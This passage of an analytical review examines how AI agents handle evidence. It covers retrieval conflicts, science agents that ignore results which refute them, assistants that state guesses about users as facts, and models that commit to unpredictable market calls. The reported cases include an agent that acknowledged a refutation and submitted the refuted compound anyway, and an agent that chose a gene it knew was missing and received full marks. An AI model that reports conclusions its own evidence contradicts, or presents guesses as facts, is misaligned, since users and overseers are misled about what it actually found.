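where *S*₁ is its average score with right pages and *S*₀ its average score with wrong ones. In their test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.7 out of 100 with right pages and −19.1 with wrong ones when it simply read the page and answered. If half the pages were right, its score would be 18.3. A method called AdaCAD, which increases the page's influence on the answer, raised the score with right pages to 66.8 but was among the worst methods with wrong pages. Of the 13 methods the researchers tested, none did well on both.

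Measuring how much a page conflicts with a model's own answer does not show which is right, because a page can change the model's predictions as much by correcting a wrong answer as by contradicting a correct one. AdaCAD gives a page more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. On wrong pages, the average weight was 0.375 when the model's own answer was correct and 0.367 when it was not.

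Pham and Tran's system keeps the two sources apart for longer:

1. The model writes notes on what it knows about the facts in the page, and repeats this several times. A note that recurs is more likely to reflect real knowledge.
2. A small trained model estimates how reliable each note is and attaches a matching hedge.
3. The main model states what the page says, what it knows itself and how the two relate. It then writes an answer that keeps both voices.
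4. If the task requires a single answer, a classifier estimates the probability that each candidate is right. It chooses the likeliest if that probability is above 50%, and otherwise declines.

In the shed example, the answer in step 3 might read: "The leaflet gives a limit of 120 square feet. I recall that the city has since lowered it to 100, but I have not found a page that confirms this." The homeowner learns what the leaflet says and has a reason to check it.

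Writing the notes preserved knowledge that was otherwise lost. Pham and Tran took questions that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could answer from memory and gave it a wrong page for each. When it only read the page and answered, it was right 8.2% of the time, even though it was allowed to use its own knowledge. When it wrote the notes, the correct answer appeared 67% of the time.

Despite the paper's title, the system does pick a winner in step 4, and to do so it needs to know how often pages are right. The classifier learned from data in which 25% of them were. If the user says that the true figure is *π*, the system multiplies the odds of any answer based on the page by

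[*π* / (1 − *π*)] / [0.25 / 0.75]

Suppose the classifier gives such an answer a 50% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 1. If the user says that 75% of pages are right, the formula gives 3 / (1/3) = 9, so the odds become 9 to 1 and the chance rises to 90%. With the correct value of *π*, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama on the researchers' own test. The best alternative scored 29.4 and 27.5.

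Users will rarely know *π*, and the classifier's estimates did not transfer well to other material. On an outside test in which 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the system with Llama scored −29.1, while a method that ignored the documents scored −9.5. On questions about housing law, where the models often had no correct knowledge of their own, Qwen scored 2.0 with the system and 11.4 without it.

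An agent can attribute each view to its source without knowing how often pages are right, and the reader can then use information the agent lacks. The homeowner knows when they ordered the shed, and a buyer's accountant may know which revenue figure came from the audit. However, Pham and Tran's scores measure only the single answer chosen in step 4, so they do not show whether readers make better decisions when they see both views. The agent also should not give every source equal weight. An answer that presented the leaflet and the amendment as two opinions about the limit would mislead the homeowner, even if it named its sources correctly.

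### When no single answer is right

Most of these tests have a correct answer that the agent could in principle find. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 541 cases with no correct answer. In each case, the agent receives memories about a fictional user and a request that leaves out the information needed to choose between those memories.

In 193 cases, the user's preference depends on a situation that the request does not mention. For example, the best way to reach a colleague may depend on where he is working. In 121 cases, the user's behaviour keeps changing, as when they repeatedly adopt and abandon a sleep routine. In the other 227, sources disagree and nobody has established which has authority. For example, one user wants to file an insurance claim for damaged equipment, and the memories contain both a written policy and a spoken exception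 to it.

Yang and colleagues have no correct answer to compare against, so they grade whether the agent recognises the conflict, explains why it exists, matches its confidence to the evidence, asks for the missing information and stays faithful to the memories. The five models they tested were better at recognising conflicts than at adjusting their recommendations or asking a useful question. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap, but these five models were given all the relevant memories, so a failed search cannot explain the gap here.

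The models did worse when a separate memory system first extracted the memories from long conversations. These systems often kept the facts but left out their time, place or source. "Prefers phone calls" and "prefers email" then look contradictory, although the original conversations may have linked one to urgent matters and the other to routine ones.

Fixed rules that always selected one memory or always gave the same cautious reply did not solve the problem here either. Yang and colleagues propose that the agent choose an action to suit each conflict, such as asking a question, giving an answer for each situation, or suggesting something the user can easily undo. For the insurance claim, the agent could advise the user to keep all the evidence and get the exception confirmed in writing before relying on it.

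## Science agents that ignore their own results

A science agent often produces the decisive evidence itself by running an experiment or a simulation, whereas a search agent may never open the page that contains it. Because the result is in the science agent's trajectory, researchers can check what the agent did with it.

### How the researchers labelled the agents' reasoning

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains, mostly in chemistry and materials research. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a material as it melts. Others required the agent to identify an unknown, such as the structure of a compound or the metal ions in a solution. Depending on the task, the agents could add reagents, request spectra, run simulations or operate a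 real microscope.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple harnesses. One of these, called ReAct, has the model write out its reasoning alongside its actions. The researchers selected 626 ReAct trajectories and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label them in two passes. In the first, it marked the steps that contained:

- a *hypothesis*, a claim about the answer that the agent could still revise;
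- a *test*, an action that seeks new information;
- *evidence*, any result that a tool returned;
- a *judgment*, the agent's interpretation of a result;
- a *commitment*, an answer the agent holds to without full support.

In the second pass, it linked related steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicted, or a hypothesis and the one that replaced it. The researchers then searched the labelled trajectories for set patterns. The table shows how many of each model's trajectories contained a pattern at least once.

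| Pattern | What counts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | The agent obtains a result and never uses it | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revision after a refutation | A result leads the agent to replace a hypothesis | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Convergent evidence | Several independent tests address one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Agents ignored evidence in 68% of all labelled trajectories and made a revision after a refutation in 26%. The three models' rates for convergent evidence averaged 7%.

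The 68% figure is the share of trajectories in which an agent ignored at least one result, not the share of results ignored. An agent that used 95% of its results and missed the rest at random would still ignore at least one in 64% of trajectories with 20 results (1 − 0.95²⁰). Longer trajectories offer more chances to ignore a result. This may be why Claude, the most accurate model, had the highest rate, since it also tended to make the most tool calls.

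Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time, but the denominator includes trajectories in which no result contradicted anything. Agents left a contradiction unresolved in 23% of Claude's trajectories, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS's. A trajectory can contain both a revision and an unresolved contradiction, so these figures do not give the share of refutations that led to a revision.

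### One refutation, step by step

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from several measurements, including a proton NMR spectrum. Each signal in the spectrum comes from hydrogen atoms in equivalent positions, and its size shows how many there are.

1. *Hypothesis.* The agent proposed an isopropyl ester, which has two methyl groups attached to the same carbon atom. Each methyl group contains three hydrogens.
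2. *Test.* It simulated the spectrum of the proposed compound.
3. *Evidence.* The simulation gave a signal from six hydrogens at position 1.46, but the measured spectrum had a signal from only three, at 1.43. This result should have changed the conclusion.
4. *Judgment.* The agent recognised the problem and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester."
5. *No revision.* It did not propose another structure, and instead used a tool to calculate a molecular formula.
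6. *Commitment.* It wrote that simulations can contain errors, listed four features as key evidence, and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

A simulation can get a signal's position slightly wrong, but the six hydrogens follow from the proposed structure. The first feature on the agent's list, a signal split into four lines, also counts against its answer. Four lines usually mean that a hydrogen has three neighbouring hydrogens, or one methyl group, but the corresponding hydrogen in an isopropyl group has two methyl groups beside it.

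### What a check of the final answer misses

A grader who saw only the final answer could not tell this agent from one that had never run the simulation, and would pass an agent that ignored its evidence but still answered correctly.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked an agent which gene identifies a certain type of cell in a dataset, after deleting that gene from the data. The agent noticed the gene was missing but chose it as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

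An agent's experiment can succeed even when its explanation is wrong. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault. Agents could raise, lower or block the activity of genes and observe the effects, then had to name the fault and propose a treatment. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored every organism to health, but Opus named the correct fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in only 35%. This is possible because a treatment can compensate for a fault elsewhere in the gene network.

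In one session, an agent tested a suspected gene in three ways. All three results were consistent with the real fault and not with a fault in the suspected gene. Fourteen experiments later, the agent named the suspected gene anyway, and its treatment worked.

*Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in a physics simulation. In eight of them, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed under other conditions.

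### Showing agents nearly complete successful trajectories

Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether a good example would help. They gave agents either the first one or two steps of an earlier successful run or all but the last one or two. The harness repeated the tool calls in those steps so that the agent could continue from there. They chose tasks that agents solved in 20 to 80% of ordinary attempts, and ran each condition 15 times.

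On tasks with a known procedure, one or two successful steps raised the success rate. When the agent had to identify compounds or ions, early steps barely helped, and the rate rose sharply only with a nearly complete successful trajectory. Nearly complete trajectories from failed runs lowered the rate on these identification tasks to 12% or less.

The paper concludes that the faulty reasoning persists even when agents are given nearly complete successful trajectories. The experiment only weakly supports this, because it measured how often agents succeeded, not how often they ignored evidence. The improvement in success rate is also hard to interpret, since a trajectory that lacks only its last step may already contain the answer.

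The researchers also argue that changes to the harness alone cannot solve the problem. In their analysis, the choice of model explained over 40% of the variation in success and the harness less than 2%. But neither harness they tested had a separate planning stage or a second agent to challenge the first, so a more elaborate one might still help.

### Whether ignored evidence had no influence

A result can affect an agent's answer even when the written trajectory doesn't clearly link the two. In the paper's example of ignored evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a list of 20 possible structures that included the correct one. It wrote that it would focus on those with methyl ester groups, then tested a methyl ester that had two carbon atoms too few to be on the list. The list probably influenced this guess, although the agent used it badly.

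An agent may also make the opposite error and discuss a result that had no effect on its answer. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer.

Zhang and Li prove that no single trajectory can show whether an agent's answer depends on its data. Two agents could take the same steps and give the same answer on one dataset but respond differently if the data changed. The researchers therefore reran the agents on altered data. For each of 18 questions about gene activity in cells, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence supported a different answer.

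Their measure, *evidence-grounded accuracy*, counts an answer only if the agent

- answers correctly with the original data;
- changes its answer, or states that the data cannot decide the question, when the evidence is missing;
- gives the new answer when the evidence is reversed.

Agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was only 41%. These figures are stronger evidence that results often fail to influence answers than a missing link in a trajectory is.

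The cause seems to be that the evidence conflicts with what the models already know. On ten of the tasks, hiding gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. Relying on prior knowledge can be reasonable, because a well-established fact about a gene may deserve more trust than one odd dataset. But an agent that does so should not present its answer as a finding from the data.

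### How reliable the labels are

Three experts checked the labels in 25 of the 626 trajectories. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of items and with the labelling model on 95.7%. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear because the experts judged nearly all the labels correct, and reviewers who approve almost everything will almost always agree.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts' average was 0.067, so when one of them rejected a label, the others rarely rejected the same one. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted measure on which the experts scored 0.853, but with two possible verdicts that measure is twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information beyond that rate.

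Ignored evidence is especially hard to label because its only sign is a missing link. The researchers told the labelling model to leave out uncertain links. The model also read only 20 messages at a time, so it could miss a result that the agent used much later. Both choices would make agents appear to ignore more evidence than they did.

In an appendix to the paper, the text also disagrees with the table it cites about the rate of revision after a refutation. The text gives 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the table gives 41% and 21%. The overall figure of 26% fits the table. The headline rates are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

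### Failing to recognise a refutation

Even when an agent keeps a refuted hypothesis, the label does not show why. Gogleva and colleagues could investigate the reason because they knew every hidden fault and could calculate what any experiment would show. They examined 43 organisms in which experiments could distinguish the real fault from at least one rival. In 91% of sessions, the agent ran such an experiment before diagnosing the fault, but it named the correct fault in only 30% of those sessions. It typically ran 16 more experiments after first obtaining the evidence, so the evidence did not come too late.

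The researchers then gave seven models the records of 43 sessions, with different amounts of help.

| What the model received | Range of accuracy across models |
|---|---|
| The record, two possible faults and the results each fault predicts | 88–100% |
| The record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The record alone | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion if they knew what to expect from each fault. They had much more trouble working that out themselves. Some agents that seem to ignore a refutation may therefore not have recognised it as one. This does not explain the isopropyl ester case, in which the agent stated the refutation in its own words.

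Revising beliefs more often would not always help. When two faults predicted results too similar to tell apart, the correct answer was that the experiment was uninformative. The models gave that answer in only 30 to 53% of cases, and otherwise mostly chose whichever prediction was numerically closer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) warns that a poor rule for updating beliefs can lead an agent to overreact to noise and discard a valid hypothesis.

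### Human scientists and newer models

Ríos-García and colleagues tested no human participants, so nobody knows how chemists would score on the same measures. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that human scientists revisit their ideas and change their minds as needed, but this describes good practice rather than a measured rate. Chemists also collect readings they never use, and may rightly suspect the instrument when one reading disagrees with many others. For a fair comparison, chemists would need to do the same tasks while thinking aloud, and the researchers would need to label the chemists' reasoning by the same rules.

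All three models in the study are now old, but later work finds similar problems in newer ones. Gogleva and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) describes a game in which models experiment on simulated drones. The leading models rarely worked out why some drones survived, and they usually lost the game.

Agents in other fields also leave out evidence they have, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did in *DRNOISE*. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tests agents that investigate computer intrusions. When eleven models had access to only some of the usual logs, their reports no longer cited enough evidence for some of the attackers' actions. In 27.3% of these cases, the agent had retrieved complete evidence but did not cite it, and in the rest it had not retrieved enough.

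Agents do sometimes revise a false belief. *Position* gave five agents partly false background information, and all five rejected the false part because of the evidence. One still defended its chosen method with an explanation that its own data contradicted.

Two proposed remedies make belief revision an explicit step. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent instructed to plan its work moved from hypotheses to tests and results, then to new hypotheses, without stating how the results changed its beliefs. Its protocol requires the agent to tie every change of belief to a specific result. This makes the reasoning easier to check, though an agent could still misinterpret the result it cites.

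In *EvoSCM* (2026), the agent maintains several competing causal models that a computer can run. It commits to predictions before each experiment and corrects the models when the results don't match. This could help with the step where the language models tested by Gogleva and colleagues had difficulty, because the agent can run the causal models to compute what each explanation predicts.

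## Personal assistants that state guesses about users as facts

Unlike the science agents, which had decisive results and did not use them, a personal assistant often has too little evidence, because people ask it for something personal before they have told it much. If it guesses and states the guess as fact, it makes the same mistake as the agent that wrote "The city does not count porches."

Google warns of this in its own product, Personal Intelligence, which launched in January 2026 and lets the Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos and other Google data. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives the example of a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might assume that they love golf, when they only go because their son plays. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives a similar example of a receipt for heavy metal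 tickets that the user had bought for their brother. Neither document reports how often such mistakes happen.

### The over-inference study

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often models make unsupported claims about a user when given little information, a fault they call *over-inference*. They created 150 fictional users, each with a profile of 15 attributes. They gave the models only three sentences in each user's own words, which typically revealed a job and one or two hobbies. Each of 12 models then did six tasks for every user, such as writing a dating profile or choosing a birthday gift.

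A model judge, Claude Opus 4.7, split the answers into 143,616 claims about the users and gave each claim one of four labels:

- *grounded*, if it restates what the user said;
- *reasonable*, if it follows from what the user said by one common-sense step;
- *stereotype*, if it rests on what people with the user's job or background are supposed to be like;
- *fabricated*, if nothing the user said supports it.

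The over-inference rate is the share of claims labelled stereotype or fabricated. The labels depend on support and not on truth.

### One user, claim by claim

One of the fictional users, Alex Chen, says that they work as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, that they went rock climbing last weekend and found it amazing, and that their cat Pixel knocked over their coffee this morning.

"The user enjoys rock climbing" is grounded, since Alex said nearly that.

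The paper's example of a reasonable claim is that another user, who wrote at 4 a.m. that they had been watching anime all night, "might be a night owl". A comparable inference about Alex would be that they live in or near Seattle. This could be wrong if Alex works remotely, but it relies on something Alex said and only one ordinary assumption.

The statement "Your apartment has a modern and functional design" is a stereotype. The only evidence for it is Alex's job, combined with a general belief about how engineers live. Even if most engineers do live that way, Alex has said nothing about their home.

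"You are looking to meet someone who shares your passion for adventure" is fabricated, because Alex has not mentioned relationships.

The paper also describes a hypothetical acquaintance who concludes from similar facts that someone prefers nature trips to city tours. Alex enjoyed climbing, so they would probably enjoy climbing again. But concluding that they prefer nature to cities also assumes that the climb was outdoors, that Alex enjoyed the setting as well as the sport, and that they like city tours less, none of which the three sentences support.

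The labels are strict in that the judge's instructions did not allow it to treat a user's request as evidence about the user. A user who asks for a dating profile probably wants to meet someone, but the judge could not count the request as support for that claim. It even labelled "The user is planning a weekend trip" as fabricated when the user had asked for a weekend itinerary. The researchers accept that their rates are therefore an upper bound for tasks that take something about the user for granted.

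### What the models did

On average, about 42% of a model's claims were over-inferences. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.9% | 37.0% | 11.3% | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.9% | 38.7% | 10.7% | 24.7% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 30.2% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 45.4% |
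| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 9.3% | 39.4% | 48.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 25.9% | 32.5% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 41.6% |

The other seven (GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-4o mini, GLM-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash) fell between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B. The better models restated the user's words only slightly more often than the worse ones. Their advantage came mostly from making reasonable inferences where the worse models invented something.

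The task made a larger difference than the model.

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15.0% | 27.2% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 39.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 35.3% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
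| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 37.5% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 40.0% | 32.9% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

A model can base a gift suggestion on a hobby the user has mentioned, but it has almost no information for describing the user's home. Letters of recommendation are expected to name achievements, so the models supplied some, such as mentoring junior colleagues.

The instructions probably raised the rates too, because they told every model to "be specific and personalized" and did not suggest asking the user for more information. Two of the tasks also invited speculation by asking what the model thinks the user's home looks like and what stresses the user. Without those two tasks, the overall rate would be about 37%. The researchers did not try other instructions or test any remedy.

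The rate also varied by type of user. It was 44.8% for the third of users who fitted common expectations of their occupation or background, 43.9% for the neutral third, and 37.0% for the third who defied expectations, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and competes in weightlifting. All 12 models had a higher rate for users who fitted expectations than for those who defied them. The groups revealed different facts, though, so part of the gap may come from how much the models could infer from those facts.

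Longer answers tended to contain a higher share of over-inferences, but length was not the only factor. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.5 made almost the same number of claims, yet their over-inference rates differed by nearly 7 percentage points.

To check the judge, one person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels. The person's label matched the judge's for 89.8% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.86), and they agreed on whether a claim was an over-inference for 95% (kappa 0.90). The person was slightly stricter, finding 14 unsupported claims among 100 that the judge called reasonable. If these labels are representative, the average rate would be nearer 46% than 42%. Because only one person labelled the claims, the check can't show whether people agree on which inferences are reasonable.

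The models' own labels were an unreliable measure of how often they guessed. When asked to label its own claims, Qwen3-8B reported an over-inference rate of 13%, compared with the judge's 48.7%, while Kimi K2.5 reported 58.2%, compared with the judge's 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to over-infer more, but the margin of error includes no relationship. A model's labels were more useful for identifying which of its own answers contained the most guesswork.

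Sun, Zhang and Sheng go further and argue that models know some of their inferences are unwarranted. When they asked the models to list what they could infer about a user, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. This is weak support, because an unsupported claim can happen to be correct, so the rate of incorrect inferences isn't comparable to the rate of unsupported claims.

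### Factual hallucination and group bias

The researchers distinguish over-inference about the user from factual hallucination about the world, such as a wrong date or court case. Over-inference is harder to check, because no reference work records whether Alex keeps plants. The two categories overlap, since many of the fabricated claims are also hallucinations. The stereotypes mostly aren't, because the model drew them from something real, such as the user's job.

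Group bias is a difference in how a model treats groups of people, so it shows up in comparisons across many decisions. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 3,776 decision scenarios and found that bias grew over time in models with a long-term memory. Over-inference, by contrast, can occur with a single user. An assistant that assumed everybody had warm lighting and a few plants would treat all groups alike and still make an unsupported claim about each person. Stereotypes, which made up about a quarter of the over-inferences, involve both problems.

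### How a guess can become a record

A user can delete a wrong guess from a dating profile, but the guess is harder to notice if the assistant saves it to *memory*, a store of notes about the user that it draws on in later conversations. The note "Lives in a minimalist apartment" looks the same whether the user said it or the assistant guessed it. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) attributes this problem to storing memories as plain text, which makes it hard to tell where a note came from and how much authority it has. An agent has a reason to ask about memories that contradict each other, but not about a single guess that nothing contradicts.

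Only a pilot with two users examined whether guesses persist, because the models in the main experiment kept no memory between tasks. Over the pilot's eight rounds of conversation, each model updated a set of notes after every message. GPT-5.5 had recorded an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth, and removed only 0.4% per round. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15.5 to 104.5. GPT-5.4 nano stayed at about 15 because it replaced most of its notes each time.

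The instructions caused some of this growth, since they allowed the models to remove an entry only if a new message directly contradicted it. Still, the researchers found no such removals. GPT-5.5 noted an "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and kept the note after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The pilot did not test whether the models later relied on such notes as facts, so it suggests but does not establish that guesses become stored facts.

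Memories from a real product appear better supported. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers. A model judge rated 77% of them as stated in or paraphrased from the user's words, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that the judge could not see. These figures don't contradict the 42%, because ChatGPT chose what to save from long histories, whereas the models in the other study had to write personal text from three facts.

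Personal assistants can save small guesses about users as facts. When one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The guess is probably right, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. Users may not know about such notes, since only 4% of the memory entries followed an explicit request to save something.

### The case for guessing

An assistant that only repeated what its user had said would be of little use. *MemBench* (2025), a test of agents' memory, requires an agent to work out a user's taste in food from the dishes they say they like. People may also mind guesses less than researchers assume. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. The participants were more curious than distressed. They were uncomfortable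 mainly when an inference misrepresented them, or when it was accurate but they did not want the system to have or use it.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng conclude that eliminating over-inference would mean eliminating personalisation, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Reasonable inferences made up about a third of all claims, and an assistant could keep these while dropping the stereotypes and inventions. It could still suggest a chalk bag for a climber. For a letter of recommendation, it could ask what the user has achieved or leave a space for it. MemBench gives the agent several statements that indicate the same taste, which is better evidence than a single remark.

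### What "you may like" changes

A hedge can correct an overstatement. If an assistant has some reason to think Alex would enjoy a climbing trip, "you may enjoy a climbing trip" is more accurate than "you love climbing trips".

But hedging a guess does not justify it if the assistant has no evidence for it. Alex has said nothing about music, so "you may like indie rock" is true only in the sense that it is true of anyone. "You probably like indie rock" is worse, because it means that Alex is more likely than not to enjoy the music. Both phrases also imply that the assistant has learned something about Alex's taste.

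The over-inference study labels claims without regard to hedging, so it does not show how much hedging helps. For example, it counts "your apartment probably has a modern, functional design" as a stereotype despite the "probably". The 42% is therefore the share of claims that lacked support, including an unknown number that the models worded as guesses.

Stating the evidence helps more. If the assistant says "You said you enjoyed climbing, so I suggest a chalk bag", Alex can see the inference and correct it. The tool that Monteiro and colleagues built shows a confidence figure for every inference and links to the messages behind it.

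An assistant must also keep the hedge when it stores a guess in memory. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon found that two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, rewrote a tentative remark as a plain fact in every test, while a store that kept the original wording never did. The remarks came from users, so the result is only indirect evidence about a model's own guesses. *AgentMemGate* (2026) provides a test for a similar case, in which a user mentions a possible change and later makes it, abandons it or leaves it open.

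Sun, Zhang and Sheng propose labelling every stored note as stated by the user, inferred by the model from particular evidence, or generated by the model without any evidence. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, similarly advises organisations to record inferences about people as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts" and to note where they came from (*What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?*, 2023, under review since June 2025).

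*HabitusMem* (2026) reports that recording the status of a memory does not guarantee that an agent will take it into account. In Kwon's tests, marking a note as unverified made some models more careful and had no effect on others. The models did much better when they could check the note against a second, reliable source.

An assistant can usually check a guess about a person by asking them. Asking helps only if the assistant acts on the answer, and Venkatachary lists overlooked corrections among Gemini's known faults. For example, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini recommends a steakhouse.

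## Agents that commit to predictions no evidence supports

A personal assistant that lacks a fact about its user can ask for it. But an agent cannot find out by asking or searching whether a share will close higher two weeks from now, because the answer depends on events that have not happened yet. This uncertainty is called *aleatoric*, while uncertainty that the right information would remove is called *epistemic*.

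Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested whether professional-looking data makes models more willing to answer such questions. Twelve models received 40 market questions, such as whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. The prompt described the model as an analyst's assistant helping a client, and asked it to choose one of three actions:

- answer, by giving its "best directional probabilistic call";
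- search the web, which could not return information about future events;
- decline, by telling the client that no tool or analysis can reliably settle the question.

Aggarwal counts any choice of the first action as a *commitment*, whatever probability the model gives.

| What the model saw | Commitment |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and the price ten trading days earlier | 14.8% |
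| A full panel of market data | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The full panel resembled a trader's screen, adding moving averages, measures of momentum and volatility, and a label for the state of the market, such as "BEAR_VOLATILE". When the panel described the wrong asset, the models almost never committed to a prediction, so figures alone were not enough to make them commit. But the models may have noticed the mismatch, in which case this result is weak evidence of how they treat figures that look relevant.

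### Invented panels

To test whether the figures had to be true, Aggarwal ran a second experiment with 24 combinations of asset and date. One version of the full panel replaced six technical indicators with the same asset's values from an earlier date. Another replaced every number and the market label with values that were consistent with each other, so that no calculation would expose the change.

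| Models | Smaller panel, real | Full panel, real | Full panel, six indicators replaced | Full panel, everything replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 24.5% | 37.6% | 38.3% | 36.8% |
| The three Claude models | 1.4% | 40.3% | 51.4% | 40.3% |

An entirely invented panel therefore raised commitment about as much as a real one. The starting point of 24.5% is much higher than the 6.5% in the first experiment because the models saw more than the bare question. Even in the condition Aggarwal's text calls "no panel", they had prices, the change over seven days and two indicators. The questions also differed between the experiments.

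Nearly all of the 24.5% came from three models, Gemma and two from OpenAI, which committed to a prediction in 88 to 100% of cases with every panel. If three of the twelve models had committed that often on the bare question, the average there would have been at least 22%. A small amount of data may have been enough to make these models commit.

The increase from the smaller panel to the full one came mostly from Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B committed only slightly more often with the full panel. The other four models never committed, although most of the output from one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, was unreadable. The overall figures therefore combine very different models, and even the same model varied between tests. Opus 4.8 never committed with the smaller panel here, but it committed in 86.1% of cases with similarly small panels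 in a further test on cryptocurrency, sports and weather. Aggarwal attributes such differences to the choice of questions.

Aggarwal concludes that the models act because of the packaging's authority rather than the information in it. The experiment supports a narrower claim. The models had no way to detect the invented numbers, so even an agent that weighed every figure carefully would have treated both panels alike. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, by contrast, a calculation could expose the impossible statistics. Aggarwal also never presented the same numbers in both a plain and a professional format. The full panel looked more authoritative and also contained more apparent evidence, so the results do not separate the effects of the two.

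In a test of seven models on 16 cryptocurrency events, the models committed to predictions more often when they were given more data. They did so in 0% of cases with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

### Whether the prices were unpredictable

Aggarwal calls the questions "provably unpredictable", relying partly on the theory of efficient markets. The theory holds that prices already reflect what traders know, so the direction of the next short-term move is close to a coin toss. Aggarwal also chose dates after the models' training had ended, so the models could not remember the outcomes, and balanced the questions so that half the prices rose and half fell.

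Outcomes that split evenly can still be predictable, as day and night are. The models' poor scores are stronger evidence of unpredictability than the even split. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0, so lower is better. The models' committed answers with the full panel scored 0.281, worse than the 0.25 (0.5²) they would have scored by always answering 50%.

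Their answers were worse than random, though, and someone who did the opposite would have been right in nearly two cases out of three. When the models gave a 55 to 65% chance of a rise, the price rose only 35% of the time, and when they gave a 35 to 45% chance, it rose 67% of the time. They probably expected recent trends to continue during a period when trends tended to reverse. Nobody could have relied on those reversals in advance, and 40 questions are too few to show a lasting pattern. But "provably" is too strong. The evidence shows that these models could not predict these prices, and theory makes it likely that others could not have either.

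Cryptocurrency, where commitment rose from 9.4% to 34.7%, is a better test than sports or weather because Aggarwal had the outcomes. Commitment rose from 4.2% to 36.8% for sports and from 9.1% to 55.7% for weather, but Aggarwal did not check those predictions against outcomes. The weather panel also included a rain forecast, which has some skill ten days ahead, so a model that repeated it may have given a good answer.

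### Knowing and acting

The paper's title contrasts what the models know with what they do. Psychologists similarly distinguish *monitoring*, or judging what one knows, from *control*, or acting on that judgment. Şenol and colleagues base their measure of epistemic honesty on this distinction.

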